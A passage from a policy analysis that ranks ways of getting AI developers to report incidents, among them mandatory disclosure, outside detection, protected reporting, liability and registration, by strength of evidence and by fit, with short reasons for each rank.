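| Mandatory disclosure | 5 | 3 | Developers are few and keep good records, but triggers are narrow |
| Detection by outsiders | 1 | 4 | Outsiders can test released models but cannot see internal ones |
| Confidential or protected reporting | 3 | 5 | It suits near misses, but developers are easy to identify |
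| Liability | 6 | 6 | It can punish an admission more than silence |

Detection by outsiders has the strongest evidence because of the short-selling experiment, despite doubts about how researchers have reused it. Registration is a close second because its studies measure what researchers reported, though without random assignment. Protected reporting has one good study of companies that disclosed their own violations. Mandatory disclosure ranks low because its studies measure crashes and injuries instead of reporting delays, and liability ranks last because its two best studies conflict.

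The ranking of these measures by fit depends on who controls the evidence. Registration and whistleblower protection rank highest because they can reach findings that never leave a developer's network. Outside detection would probably rank first if investigators had a legal right to see a developer's logs and run its models, instead of depending on an invitation.
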